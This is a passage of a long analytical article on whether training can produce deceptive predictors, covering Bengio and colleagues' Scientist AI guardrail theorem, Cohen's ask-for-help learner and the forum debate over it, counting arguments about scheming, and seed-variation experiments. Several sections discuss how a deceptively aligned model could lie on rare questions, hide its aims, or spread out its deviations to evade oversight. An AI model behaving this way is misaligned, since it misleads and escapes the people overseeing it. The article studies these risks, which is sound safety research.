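A tiny initial fraction of dangerous predictors gives no protection if training raises it enough. The theorem requires C_bad to be finite, but the bound is useful only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because the objective rewards coherence and fit to the data, regardless of the harm a predictor would cause. Training could then raise the dangerous fraction only if being dangerous happened to correlate with features that the optimiser responds to.

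That rules out the most obvious way for training to favour dangerous predictors, but it doesn't quantify how much training might favour them by accident. According to the appendix, K, the logarithm of this accidental enrichment, should grow no faster than the number of harm-relevant errors, m, while the term dΨ grows with the vastly larger number of possible questions. But if the share of error that harm requires shrinks as questions are added, dΨ also grows only with m, and the result depends on the constants. In the example with a hundred relevant dimensions, a threshold of 100 times the average share gives an exponent of 4,744 nats, or about 47 per dimension, which leaves a large margin for enrichment. A threshold of twice the average gives only about 15 nats in total, which enrichment of a fifth of a nat per dimension would be enough to cancel.

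Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for enrichment by taking predictors with matched losses, defining a measurable proxy for danger, and checking whether gradients, curvature or the state of the optimiser predict it. If they predict it well, K is large. In the interview, Bengio also said that injecting noise into training would help secure the guarantee. The paper says more cautiously that noise may dilute any accidental concentration on dangerous predictors, and that its effect on C_bad still needs theoretical and experimental study. These questions are part of a wider dispute over whether we can infer much about what training produces from fractions at initialisation.

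### Distance from an unknown posterior

The loss that defines the bands measures distance from the Bayesian posterior, which nobody can compute because it would require weighing every causal model the prior allows, including computer programs of unlimited length. Developers would have to train on some measurable substitute, and two predictors with the same measured loss could lie at quite different distances from the posterior. The proof works for any sorting, so one could sort predictors by the substitute instead. But the geometric argument that R_shell is small treats the loss as a distance from the honest answers, so that argument would need a new basis.

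Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry that approximation would bring back a motive for deception by arguing that an approximate objective still contains no reward for steering the world. Where the approximation is poor, they would use wider safety margins and have the system abstain more often. This response does not establish how many dangerous predictors share a loss that developers can measure.

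The posterior is also the standard for what counts as harmful. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, the posterior will underestimate it, and a predictor that underestimates it to the same degree will not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues treat the adequacy of the posterior as a separate question that their theorems do not settle.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises a related doubt about LawZero's overall plan but does not discuss the theorem. Its author argues that data alone cannot reveal what causes what, because a correlation may also reflect reverse causation, a common cause or the way the data were selected. Learning causes would then require either prior assumptions or actions in the world, and the plan avoids training through action. This would matter a lot for a guardrail, which has to estimate what an answer or an action would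 cause. One commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio holds that the predictor can learn without acting, from records of other agents' actions and what followed, including scientific experiments. Records of experiments contain causal information, so the objection is strongest for questions that no relevant experiment has tested.

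The same post warns that even an honest predictor could be unsafe. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an agent to solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues would rely on the guardrail to withhold the answer if the estimated harm is high enough. Their theorem does not help here, because the danger comes from an accurate answer.

Another worry is that the posterior might favour an explanation of the data that involves a hidden, malicious agent. Bengio and colleagues answer that such an explanation should appear among the Explainer's statements, where people could find it. They add that if an honest predictor assigned high probability to such an agent, it would also predict the harm the agent would do, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. If the network instead used this explanation to shape its answers, it would be departing from the posterior,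 and the argument about rare patterns of error would apply to it.

Bengio and colleagues describe how experimenters might try to refute that argument. They would train many predictors from independent starting points, group them into narrow loss bands, and search each band for dangerous ones, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many would show either that R_shell is not small or that training had made dangerous predictors more common in that band. Telling these apart requires samples from before training, but a randomly initialised network will practically never have near-optimal loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest that sampling methods from statistical physics might reach such networks. They also concede that such experiments can refute a small R_shell but cannot certify one. A search of a million predictors would probably find nothing dangerous whether the true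 fraction were one in a billion or 10^−20,000.

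## The case that a Bayesian learner allows only a limited number of deviations

Dangerous hypotheses might not need to be rare if the learner also considers an honest one and lowers the probability it assigns to any hypothesis that an outcome contradicts.

### From a tiny average to a large sum

A Bayesian mixture is a predictor built from a collection of hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, and the weights sum to one. The mixture's probability for an outcome is the weighted average of the probabilities the hypotheses give it. After each outcome, the learner multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights so they again sum to one.

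Suppose the true hypothesis μ has prior weight w. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence of outcomes x is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w times μ's probability for x. So

mixture(x) ≥ w × μ(x),

an inequality on which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, build their proofs. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the truth by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is.

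For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses, and the honest one starts with one thousandth of the weight of the deviating one. The limit is then 6.9 nats. When the deviating hypothesis first gives a harm a probability of 1 percent instead of 99 percent, the mixture gives it 1.1 percent. If the harm happens, the honest hypothesis's weight relative to the deviating one rises by a factor of 99. The mixture then gives about 10 percent at the next such deviation and, if that harm also happens, about 90 percent at the one after. The expected excess losses on these three answers total about 6.7 nats, nearly the whole limit.

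The predictor in the running example lies on one training question in 100 million, which adds 0.000000045 nats to its average loss. Over 10 trillion scored answers, it would tell about 100,000 lies at 4.5 nats each, for a total of 450,000 nats, or about 650,000 bits, of evidence against it. Bayes' rule uses this total rather than the average, which divides it by 10 trillion.

An honest version of this predictor would give the same answers except where the predictor lies. Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior weight, so the deviating hypothesis could keep the higher posterior weight only if the honest version took about 650,000 more bits to describe. With a difference of 100 bits, the deviating hypothesis would keep the higher weight for about 15 lies, or 1.5 billion scored answers.

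This argument works only if the twin is among the hypotheses. An honest hypothesis that was slightly worse at ordinary forecasting could have a higher total loss than the deviating one. If it gave every fair coin a 50.015 percent chance of heads, and all the questions were about coins, its errors would also add about 450,000 nats to its loss. The evidence must also be new, since reusing the same records adds no information.

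The honest target in the Scientist AI design is a Bayesian posterior. The bound therefore limits how far a malicious explanation of the data could distort the target's predictions on questions whose answers are eventually revealed, but it doesn't limit how far a trained network deviates from the target.

### Where the bound gives no protection

A hypothesis loses weight only when someone scores its answers, so it can keep giving false answers indefinitely if they concern only things that nobody observes, such as a minister's real motive. A dangerous answer can also pass the guardrail if the hypothesis overstates the harm expected without the release, since nobody can check that estimate once the release goes ahead.

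A deviating hypothesis also loses no weight relative to its honest twin before its first lie, because the two give the same answers until then and every outcome multiplies both weights by the same factor. In the example with 1,000-to-1 odds, the mixture gives a probability of 1.1 percent at the first lie even if a trillion honest answers came before it. The bound counts this as an expected loss of about 4.4 nats, but it doesn't rule out irreversible harm from that lie.

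The bound also requires the learner to keep using many hypotheses. If 1,000 hypotheses of roughly equal weight each give a false answer to a different question, and another with slightly less weight gives none, a single false answer hardly affects the mixture, because the other hypotheses outweigh it. But a learner that always follows the hypothesis with the highest weight could follow each of the 1,000 in turn and repeat its false answer. Cohen and colleagues note that error bounds for this kind of learner typically grow in proportion to 1/w, while bounds for a full mixture grow with ln(1/w). If w is 2^−100, 1/w is about 10^30 and ln(1/w) is about 69.

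### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed a learner that could catch even a first lie. It imitates a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job, and can hand control to the demonstrator at any step. For a predictor, the demonstrator would have to be some source of correct answers.

The learner keeps a set of weighted models of the demonstrator and updates the weights only on steps where the demonstrator acts. At each step it ranks the models by weight and retains each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The probability that the learner takes a given action is the lowest that any retained model assigns to it. When the retained models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks for help.

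Suppose the learner can report "harm" or "no harm". An honest model gives "harm" a probability of 99 percent and "no harm" 1 percent, and a deviating model does the reverse. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 1 percent for each report, so the learner makes each report unaided 1 percent of the time and asks for help the other 98 percent. Its chance of reporting "no harm" unaided is therefore the same as if it had followed the honest model. This holds even if the deviating model has far more weight, as long as the honest model is still in the retained set.

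The proofs assume that the true model of the demonstrator is among the learner's hypotheses, with some prior weight w. The designers also have to set α well below w. The true model then stays in the retained set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99.9 percent if α is a thousandth of w. The main theorem about requests for help is

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, |A| is the number of possible actions, and E denotes the expected value.

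This theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities but does not cap the number of requests. Requests have to become rarer, but they might never stop. For example, if θₜ fell as 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the learner would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first 100 million.

The limit is also extremely loose. With w at one in a thousand, α at one in a million and two possible actions, it is about 5 × 10^22. If α is set in proportion to w, the limit grows as the fourth power of 1/w, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness.

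Another of their theorems, which covers whole courses of events, shows that if the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause some disaster, the learner is unlikely to cause it either, as long as the environment reacts the same way whoever chose the action. If the demonstrator would never cause the disaster, the learner has no chance of causing it while the true model is retained. If the disaster is merely improbable under the demonstrator, the proven limit on the learner's probability falls only with a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability, so it gives little assurance about ordinary rare accidents.

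In a simulation, the learner asked for help far less often than the theorem allows. It imitated a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, and it started with about half a million models of the agent's choices. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times across 20 runs, and no client quit. If the models started with equal weight, the theorem would allow around 10^50 requests. However, every model in the simulation chose features with fixed probabilities for each client, so the simulation did not test the case that matters most here, a model that behaves well for years and then deviates.

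### How many requests it would take

Cohen presented the work in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), an AI Alignment Forum post that led to a long debate in the comments. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began the debate with a hard case. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses about what a person would do, only one of them correct, and the learner faces 1,000 decisions. On one decision, all 999 bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, 998 of the bad hypotheses predict the right action, and the remaining one implies that the right action would be catastrophic.

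At first, one hypothesis contradicts the other 999 at every decision. The learner can't tell whether that one is the honest hypothesis or a false alarm, so it has to ask every time. A learner that followed the majority would make at most one mistake, but that mistake would be the catastrophe. Cohen agreed with the conclusion, but noted that the learner would rule out some bad hypotheses along the way. Preventing every deviation can therefore take a number of requests proportional to 1/w, even though the mixture's total loss grows only with ln(1/w).

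This is a serious problem if w is tiny. Christiano considered models a trillion bits long, for which 1/w would be 2 to the power of a trillion. Cohen replied that ordinary data would quickly eliminate most competitors. He guessed that at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth would fail to predict the first paragraph the learner read. Once only competent hypotheses remained, the number of requests would depend on the weight of the deviating ones relative to the true one.

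Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made that ratio explicit in a short sketch. She assumed two possible answers and hypotheses that make definite predictions. The true hypothesis has prior weight of at least δ, and the malicious ones have a combined weight of at most ε. The learner starts by discarding every hypothesis with weight below δ. It gives an answer only if all remaining hypotheses agree on it, or if those predicting it outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε. Otherwise it requests the correct answer. While the total remaining weight is well above ε, each request eliminates about half of it. After that, each request eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so the learner makes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests in total. If ε is 1 percent and δ is one in a million, that is about 10,000 requests.

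Christiano accepted this for people whose choices are fully predictable. If choices are partly random and a malicious hypothesis can shift the probabilities slightly, he expected something like ε²/δ² requests, or 100 million in the same example. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, and even 2^100 requests would take about 40 trillion years at a billion a second. He reasoned that 100 bits is a tiny fraction of a trillion-bit model, so a deviating model could easily be that much shorter than the honest one. Cohen guessed that the deviating model would be longer, because it has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it.

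The ratio matters most if the deviations fall on different questions. Cohen pointed out that one request is enough to stop a single deviating model, even if it has a million times the weight of the true model. He also argued that agents simulated inside different hypotheses would have little reason to spread out their deviations, because each would prefer the most valuable moment, and one request at that moment would expose them all. Christiano replied that if the learner is almost certain to make a request at the best moment, a competent agent would do better to pick a less valuable one. With a billion such agents and a billion requests, the learner could expect to lose about as much as it would at the billionth-best opportunity for harm.

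Christiano's reply seems stronger, and deviations could be spread out even without any strategy. If a deviating model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there is room to add 100 bits that specify any one of 2^100 different triggers.

Evan Hubinger, who was lead author on the paper that introduced deceptive alignment, suggested that the deviating hypotheses might all match the true one's predictions until it dropped out of the retained set, and only then deviate. Cohen answered that a small enough α prevents this. While hypotheses make the same predictions, their relative weights don't change, so the delay does not push the true one out.

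All these schemes also depend on asking for help being safe. Kosoy listed this as an assumption to question, and Christiano worried that many well-behaved systems might stop and wait for help at the same time. The guardrail's natural equivalent of asking is to withhold the answer, which is usually safe but could be harmful in an emergency.

### Whether neural networks inherit the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses, the assumption that the hypotheses include the truth and the need to choose α well. The assumption is easier to defend for an imitator, since designers can make the imitator larger than the person or program it models. A predictor of the whole world is part of that world and cannot contain a complete model of it. Cohen suggested that a model of everything outside the computer would work as well, as long as nothing breaks into the computer. Even that model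 would be far too large for any real system to represent exactly, so in practice the learner would have only approximations. The honest approximation would then have to be about as accurate on ordinary questions as the deviating ones.

Hubinger first objected that the paper excluded the problem by assumption because it treated the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another commenter, explained that Bayesian updating represents the training process, and that the hypotheses it selects among could be scheming agents. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the work, but he still doubted that it would apply to neural networks, because ordinary training searches locally for one good network and does not keep a weighted collection of alternatives.

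Cohen conceded that his method relies on error bounds and that neural networks, which lack them, are a harder case. He thought that learning algorithms with proven bounds might be safer building blocks for advanced AI. The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Christiano expected efficient systems to run one hypothesis most of the time, and estimated that running enough hypotheses for Kosoy's scheme would multiply the computation for each answer by about ε/δ.

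Kosoy proposed training several networks from different random starting points and having the system ask for help when they disagree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. If only an occasional run produces a hidden aim, as Bengio and colleagues would expect, the other networks would contradict that network's false answers and the system would ask for help. But if training tends to produce the same hidden aim every time, all the networks could give the same false answer and the system would have no reason to ask.

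## Whether counting possible predictors says what training will produce

Researchers on both sides of this dispute count possible systems and reach opposite conclusions. Those who expect hidden aims count the aims that would lead a system to behave well in training, and find far more dishonest aims than honest ones. Bengio and colleagues count patterns of answers and find that only a tiny share are harmful.

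### Aims and answers

In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger explained the count of aims with an analogy. Suppose the Christian God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he is determined to obey it. Blaise Pascal, who stands for a deceptively aligned model, follows it because he expects punishment otherwise. There is only one possible Christ, because only one set of values matches God's exactly. There are several possible Luthers, because a person can identify the Bible in several equivalent ways. There are a huge number of possible Pascals, because almost any long-term aim would give a person reason to avoid punishment.

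Carlsmith separates a strict version of this argument from a hazy one. In the strict version, schemers outnumber the other models that score well, so training will probably select a schemer. In the hazy version, which he finds more convincing, there seem to be many ways a model could end up scheming, so people should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that the hazy version is not especially principled.

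Bengio and colleagues' count points to the opposite conclusion from Hubinger's, with an illustrative figure of 10^−20,000 for their chatbot example, but both counts could be right. Hubinger considers only models that already pursue some objective and asks what that objective is likely to be, whereas Bengio and colleagues also include predictors that pursue nothing. If one predictor in a trillion had an aim, and 999 out of 1,000 such aims were harmful, nearly all predictors would be harmless even though nearly all aims were harmful. For a system trained only to predict, the main disagreement is therefore about how often training produces an aim at all, which a count of possible aims does not measure.

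In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from the end of 2023, the AI researcher Alex Turner considered the argument that a network trained on many tasks will probably pursue one goal throughout, because this is simpler than having separate machinery for each kind of task. He called this extremely weak evidence. He thought the example of human learning added a little, but not enough to raise the probability above a few percent. The other participant thought such arguments were weak but real evidence, which a better understanding of how networks work could replace. Hubinger himself has said that he considers deceptive alignment unlikely, though possible, in models trained purely to predict, and that he worries more about later stages of training.

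### The same question with three answers

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much a count depends on what one counts. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle. It is 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and the puzzle doesn't specify which set to use.

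Counting possible goals means treating them as roughly equally likely, and the simplest estimate by Bengio and colleagues treats wrong answers as independent. Neither assumption describes how training works. A commenter on the post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any space of goals one might choose. The post's author replied that this was just another counting argument, which counted spaces instead of goals.

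The author also gave a biological example. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Most would produce something like a blob of brain tissue. But intelligent animals with legs are common, because evolution selected for legs. We can infer little from how rare a trait is among the possibilities until we know how the process selects. The author still regards counts as some evidence, but thinks they should carry less weight the less they reflect how developers actually train systems.

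### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that the same kind of reasoning would have predicted that neural networks cannot generalize. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits (matches its training data without learning the underlying pattern) can do almost anything on other inputs. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalize, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that overfit.

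Belrose and Pope counted the possible functions for a network trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which allows about 10^430,100,828 different functions from pairs to sums. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of them correctly. Belrose and Pope tried to compute what share of these would also get more than half of the other problems right, but it was too small for standard software. Calculated with logarithms, the share is about one in 10^185,000,000 if the test covers every remaining problem. Yet real networks trained on this task do generalize. The count also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions, but wider networks usually generalize better.

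Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this, as Belrose and Pope describe, by training networks with an added reward for failing on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks classified nearly all their training data correctly but scored below 53 percent on new data, where guessing would score 50. A network trained normally scored 98.5 percent on new data. The poisoned networks were usually close to the normal ones in the space of possible weights, so training passes near many bad solutions without ending up in one.

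Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. They think it works for dice only because people make dice to be fair. They also reject a narrower version of the principle, based on the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that it applies only to the most fundamental variables in an explanation. This version would support counting goals if a network stored its goal in a separate slot and its behaviour followed from that goal. Belrose and Pope think goals are usually summaries of behaviour, and that a general-purpose engine able to pursue any goal would take a lot of resources for a network to learn. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1 percent or less.

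Belrose and Pope's view of goals is less reassuring about selective deviation than about ordinary behaviour. Some philosophers have said that a frog snapping at flies might really be aiming at small black dots. Belrose and Pope think this makes no practical difference, because what matters is that a system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. A selective deviator behaves well in nearly all of those situations. But two aims that differ only on a few rare questions could still lead to very different outcomes, even if "aim" is just a name for a pattern of answers.

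### Counting settings instead of functions

Defenders of the count replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many different settings can produce the same function. Hubinger argued that a sound count must include all these settings, or all the programs that implement a given function, and that such a count would correctly predict generalization.

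Suppose a network is like a program of exactly 1,000 bits. If memorizing the training answers takes 600 bits, the other 400 can take any values, so 2^400 programs memorize, and each might compute a different function. If the general rule takes only 100 bits, the other 900 make no difference to the output, so 2^900 programs compute that one function. Functions that memorize could therefore outnumber the general rule by 2^400 to one, even though programs that compute the rule outnumber programs that memorize by 2^500 to one.

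Counting programs amounts to arguing from simplicity, because each bit that a function doesn't need doubles the number of programs that compute it. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes present the strict counting argument as a simplicity argument, and that Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. He thinks people who discuss simplicity this way are often too vague about which notion of it they mean and in what sense training selects for it. Belrose and Pope deny that reasoning about programs applies to neural networks.

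When every unnecessary bit doubles the number of programs, the number of possible aims has little effect on how common programs with aims are. Suppose an honest predictor takes 300 of the 1,000 bits, the machinery for pursuing an aim takes 50 more, and specifying the aim takes another 20. Then 2^700 programs are honest, and 2^630 have any particular aim. There are 2^20 possible aims, about a million, so 2^650 programs have one. Programs with an aim are therefore 2^−50 times as common as honest ones, a ratio that depends only on the 50 bits of machinery. If specifying the aim took 30 bits, there would be about a thousand times as many possible aims, but each would be about a thousandth as common, so the total would be the same.

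Hubinger reaches the opposite result because he assumes that every model being compared needs machinery for pursuing objectives. In his talk, honest and deceptive models share a model of the world and an optimization procedure, and differ only in their objectives. If specifying the honest objective takes 20 bits, while a deceptive model can have almost any objective, deceptive models are about a million times as common. His assumption may be reasonable for a system trained to carry out long tasks, but a predictor can just report its estimate, and it isn't clear that doing so requires this machinery.

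Experiments with simple agents also suggest that counting possible aims can mislead. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes one in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. A huge number of odd strategies would also have fitted those levels, but training did not produce any of them. Another commenter replied that such agents are far too limited to scheme, so the result is little evidence about more capable ones. For a capable schemer, getting the right answer in training would serve almost any aim, so moving the coin would not distinguish between aims.

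Carlsmith replied differently, accepting that someone who knew nothing about training might reasonably have expected overfitting and been wrong. He compared this to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. Learning that Bob went golfing last week, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, hardly changes that guess. For the success of neural networks to count against scheming, critics would have to identify a property that training favours and show that honest models have it and schemers lack it.

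Belrose and Pope suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This may make selective deviation somewhat less likely. But an honest predictor must also respond sharply to small changes, because adding "not" to a statement can move its probability from 1 percent to 99 percent.

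### Whether the critique reaches the loss-band argument

Accurate predictors are extremely rare among randomly initialised networks, but training still produces them. Rarity alone is therefore not a reason to think training won't produce a given kind of network. Bengio and colleagues avoid this objection by comparing only predictors whose loss falls within a given band.

The overfitting example is harder to dismiss because it also compares systems with equal training loss. The functions that memorize and the function that adds correctly all get the 992 training problems right. Nothing in the training data rewards correct answers on the other problems, yet training reliably finds functions that make up only one in 10^185,000,000 if all are counted equally. By comparison, the 10^−20,000 in the chatbot example is not especially small.

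Bengio and colleagues could answer in two ways. First, their ideal objective covers every query, so a network that had only memorized its training data would fall into a different band. They say generalization then becomes a question of how well training optimizes the objective. But a real training run covers only a sample of queries, and on that sample the memorizing network would do as well as the one that can add. Second, their theorem weights predictors by how often random initialisation produces them, which is the kind of weighting Hubinger recommends. If random networks that fit the addition problems also tend to add correctly, the theorem's count would have predicted generalization.

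So the critique undermines the illustrations of how small the dangerous fraction might be, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Those illustrations are much closer to counting functions than parameter settings. In the addition example, the equivalent of the appendix's correction for uneven initialisation, K_μ, would have to be hundreds of millions of nats.

A preference for simple functions could make coordinated errors much more common than counting every error pattern equally would suggest. Listing 10,000 unrelated errors among ten billion harm questions takes about 214,000 bits. If a rule that produced 10,000 errors took 1,000 bits, and each bit halved the weight, the rule would have about 2^213,000 times as much weight as a typical set of 10,000 unrelated errors. Harmless rules, such as a quirk about lighthouses, would gain weight in the same way. The dangerous fraction then depends on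 what share of the simple rules at a given loss would cause harm, which can't be determined by counting error patterns equally.

### Trained networks and random ones

Counting parameter settings helps predict what training will produce only if training selects networks roughly in proportion to how often they occur at random. Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this in work that Hubinger summarizes in his talk. They compared the probability that gradient descent, the usual training method, would produce a particular model with the probability of getting the same model by drawing weights at random from the initialisation distribution and keeping only the networks that perform well. The two probabilities were strongly related, though not identical. Hubinger takes this to mean that the random distribution of starting weights explains most of what networks learn beyond their data, and that the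 details of gradient descent matter much less.

He also describes evidence for the opposite view. Researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on the same data, and some of the resulting models generalized in completely different ways. Reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can also succeed or fail by chance. Hubinger leaned slightly toward the view that similar training runs reach similar solutions, but thought both views were still plausible. Differences between runs don't by themselves contradict Mingard and colleagues, since random sampling would also give different networks on different draws. Training would contradict them if it produced some kinds of network much more or less often than random sampling does.

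If training does resemble random sampling at a given loss, this would support the assumption of Bengio and colleagues that training doesn't greatly increase the dangerous fraction within a band. It would equally support Hubinger's simplicity argument, which also assumes that the path of training doesn't matter much. The experiments show that a predictor's probability at initialisation is a reasonable guide to how likely training is to produce it, but they do not show how much of that probability belongs to predictors with hidden aims.

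These comparisons also provide little evidence about very rare outcomes. Training 100,000 networks isn't enough to reliably measure the frequency of a result that occurs in one run in a billion. Training could make such a result a thousand times more common and the comparison would look the same. The poisoned networks have a related limitation, since they were wrong on nearly half of the new examples, whereas a predictor that lies once in 100 million questions would be indistinguishable from an honest one on the same test.

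Direct sampling is also impossible for models as large as language models. If a random network had an even chance of getting each yes-or-no question right, it would take about a million draws to find one that got 20 questions right, and about 10^301 to find one that got 1,000 right. Researchers therefore have to estimate indirectly how often random networks would produce a given result.

### A test of the two counts

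The two sides make different predictions about how quickly harmful patterns become rarer as they require more errors. One could test these predictions by training many small predictors from independent starting points in an artificial world where the honest probabilities are known exactly. The experimenters would choose an outcome that requires several wrong answers, then count how many predictors of similar loss give the first wrong answer, the first two, the first three and so on.

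If each error occurs in 10 percent of predictors and the errors are independent, the shares of predictors that make one, two, three and four given errors should be 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent. But if half a percent of the predictors have a common cause that produces all the errors, the shares would be about 10, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.5 percent, and would then stop falling. That levelling-off would show that estimates based on independent errors are far too low. In worlds small enough for random sampling, the experimenters could repeat the measurement on random networks with the same loss. If the shares levelled off at a higher value among the trained networks, that would mean training had made the pattern more common.

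A common cause could still be a false belief rather than an aim. To tell them apart, the experimenters could change the situation so that different wrong answers would bring about the same outcome. A predictor with a false belief should keep making its old errors, while one with an aim should switch to the new ones. Like the search that Bengio and colleagues describe, the test could miss rare cases. It would also need networks that can pursue an aim, and networks small enough to sample at random may not be able to.

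## Models with equal test loss that behave differently on rare inputs

Researchers can see how differently models with equal test loss behave on unusual inputs by training the same model many times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the results. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, usually the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Neither the training nor the usual test favours one of these predictors over another, so which one the developers get depends on arbitrary details, and its faults differ from run to run. A different problem arises when making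 a mistake improves a network's performance on the data. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs came to rely on the ink. Every network trained on those photographs should have the same fault.

### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, changing only the random initialisation. On ordinary test photographs the models averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the pixelated one.

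Models with similar accuracy can also disagree on many inputs. The 50 models all scored close to 26 percent on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. But a typical pair of them gave different labels to 51 percent of those photographs, compared with 25 percent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Larger models trained on more data had the same problem. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned such a model 30 times, its accuracy varied by 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

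They also compared ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and differ only in their random initialisation before fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera. Accuracy varied more between the models on a fifth type than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs from the fifth type would not easily explain the extra variation. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but for the new camera, the same predicted probability corresponded to different rates of disease depending on the model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers in medical imaging should require stronger evidence before calling one model better than another, because differences between random seeds can look like real improvements.

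### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out examples, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1 percent of the answers on average.

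McCoy and colleagues then tested sentence pairs designed to make a shortcut fail. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies only on matching words will predict that it does. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent and averaged 19 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

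This range is too wide to come from chance errors on individual sentences. If every model had made independent errors at the average rate, the standard deviation of accuracy on 1,000 such pairs would have been about 1.2 points, but it was 17. The models must have differed in how much they relied on the shortcut, and a model that relied on it heavily got nearly all the pairs wrong for the same reason. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models using grammar and the models matching words occupy separate low-loss regions in the space of possible weights.

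Other errors appeared in every run. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but none of the 100 models got more than 4 percent of such passive sentences right.

Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ greatly in how much they rely on gender stereotypes about jobs. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT model five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

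Smaller differences between runs may be noise in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 percentage points on the actual test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Most of the apparent variation therefore came from which questions were in the test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

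### Repeated pretraining runs

Most of these experiments repeated only fine-tuning, not the pretraining that produces a pure predictor. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated pretraining. It released 45 new runs in addition to five existing ones, for a total of ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two runs of the largest model whose loss had spiked during training.

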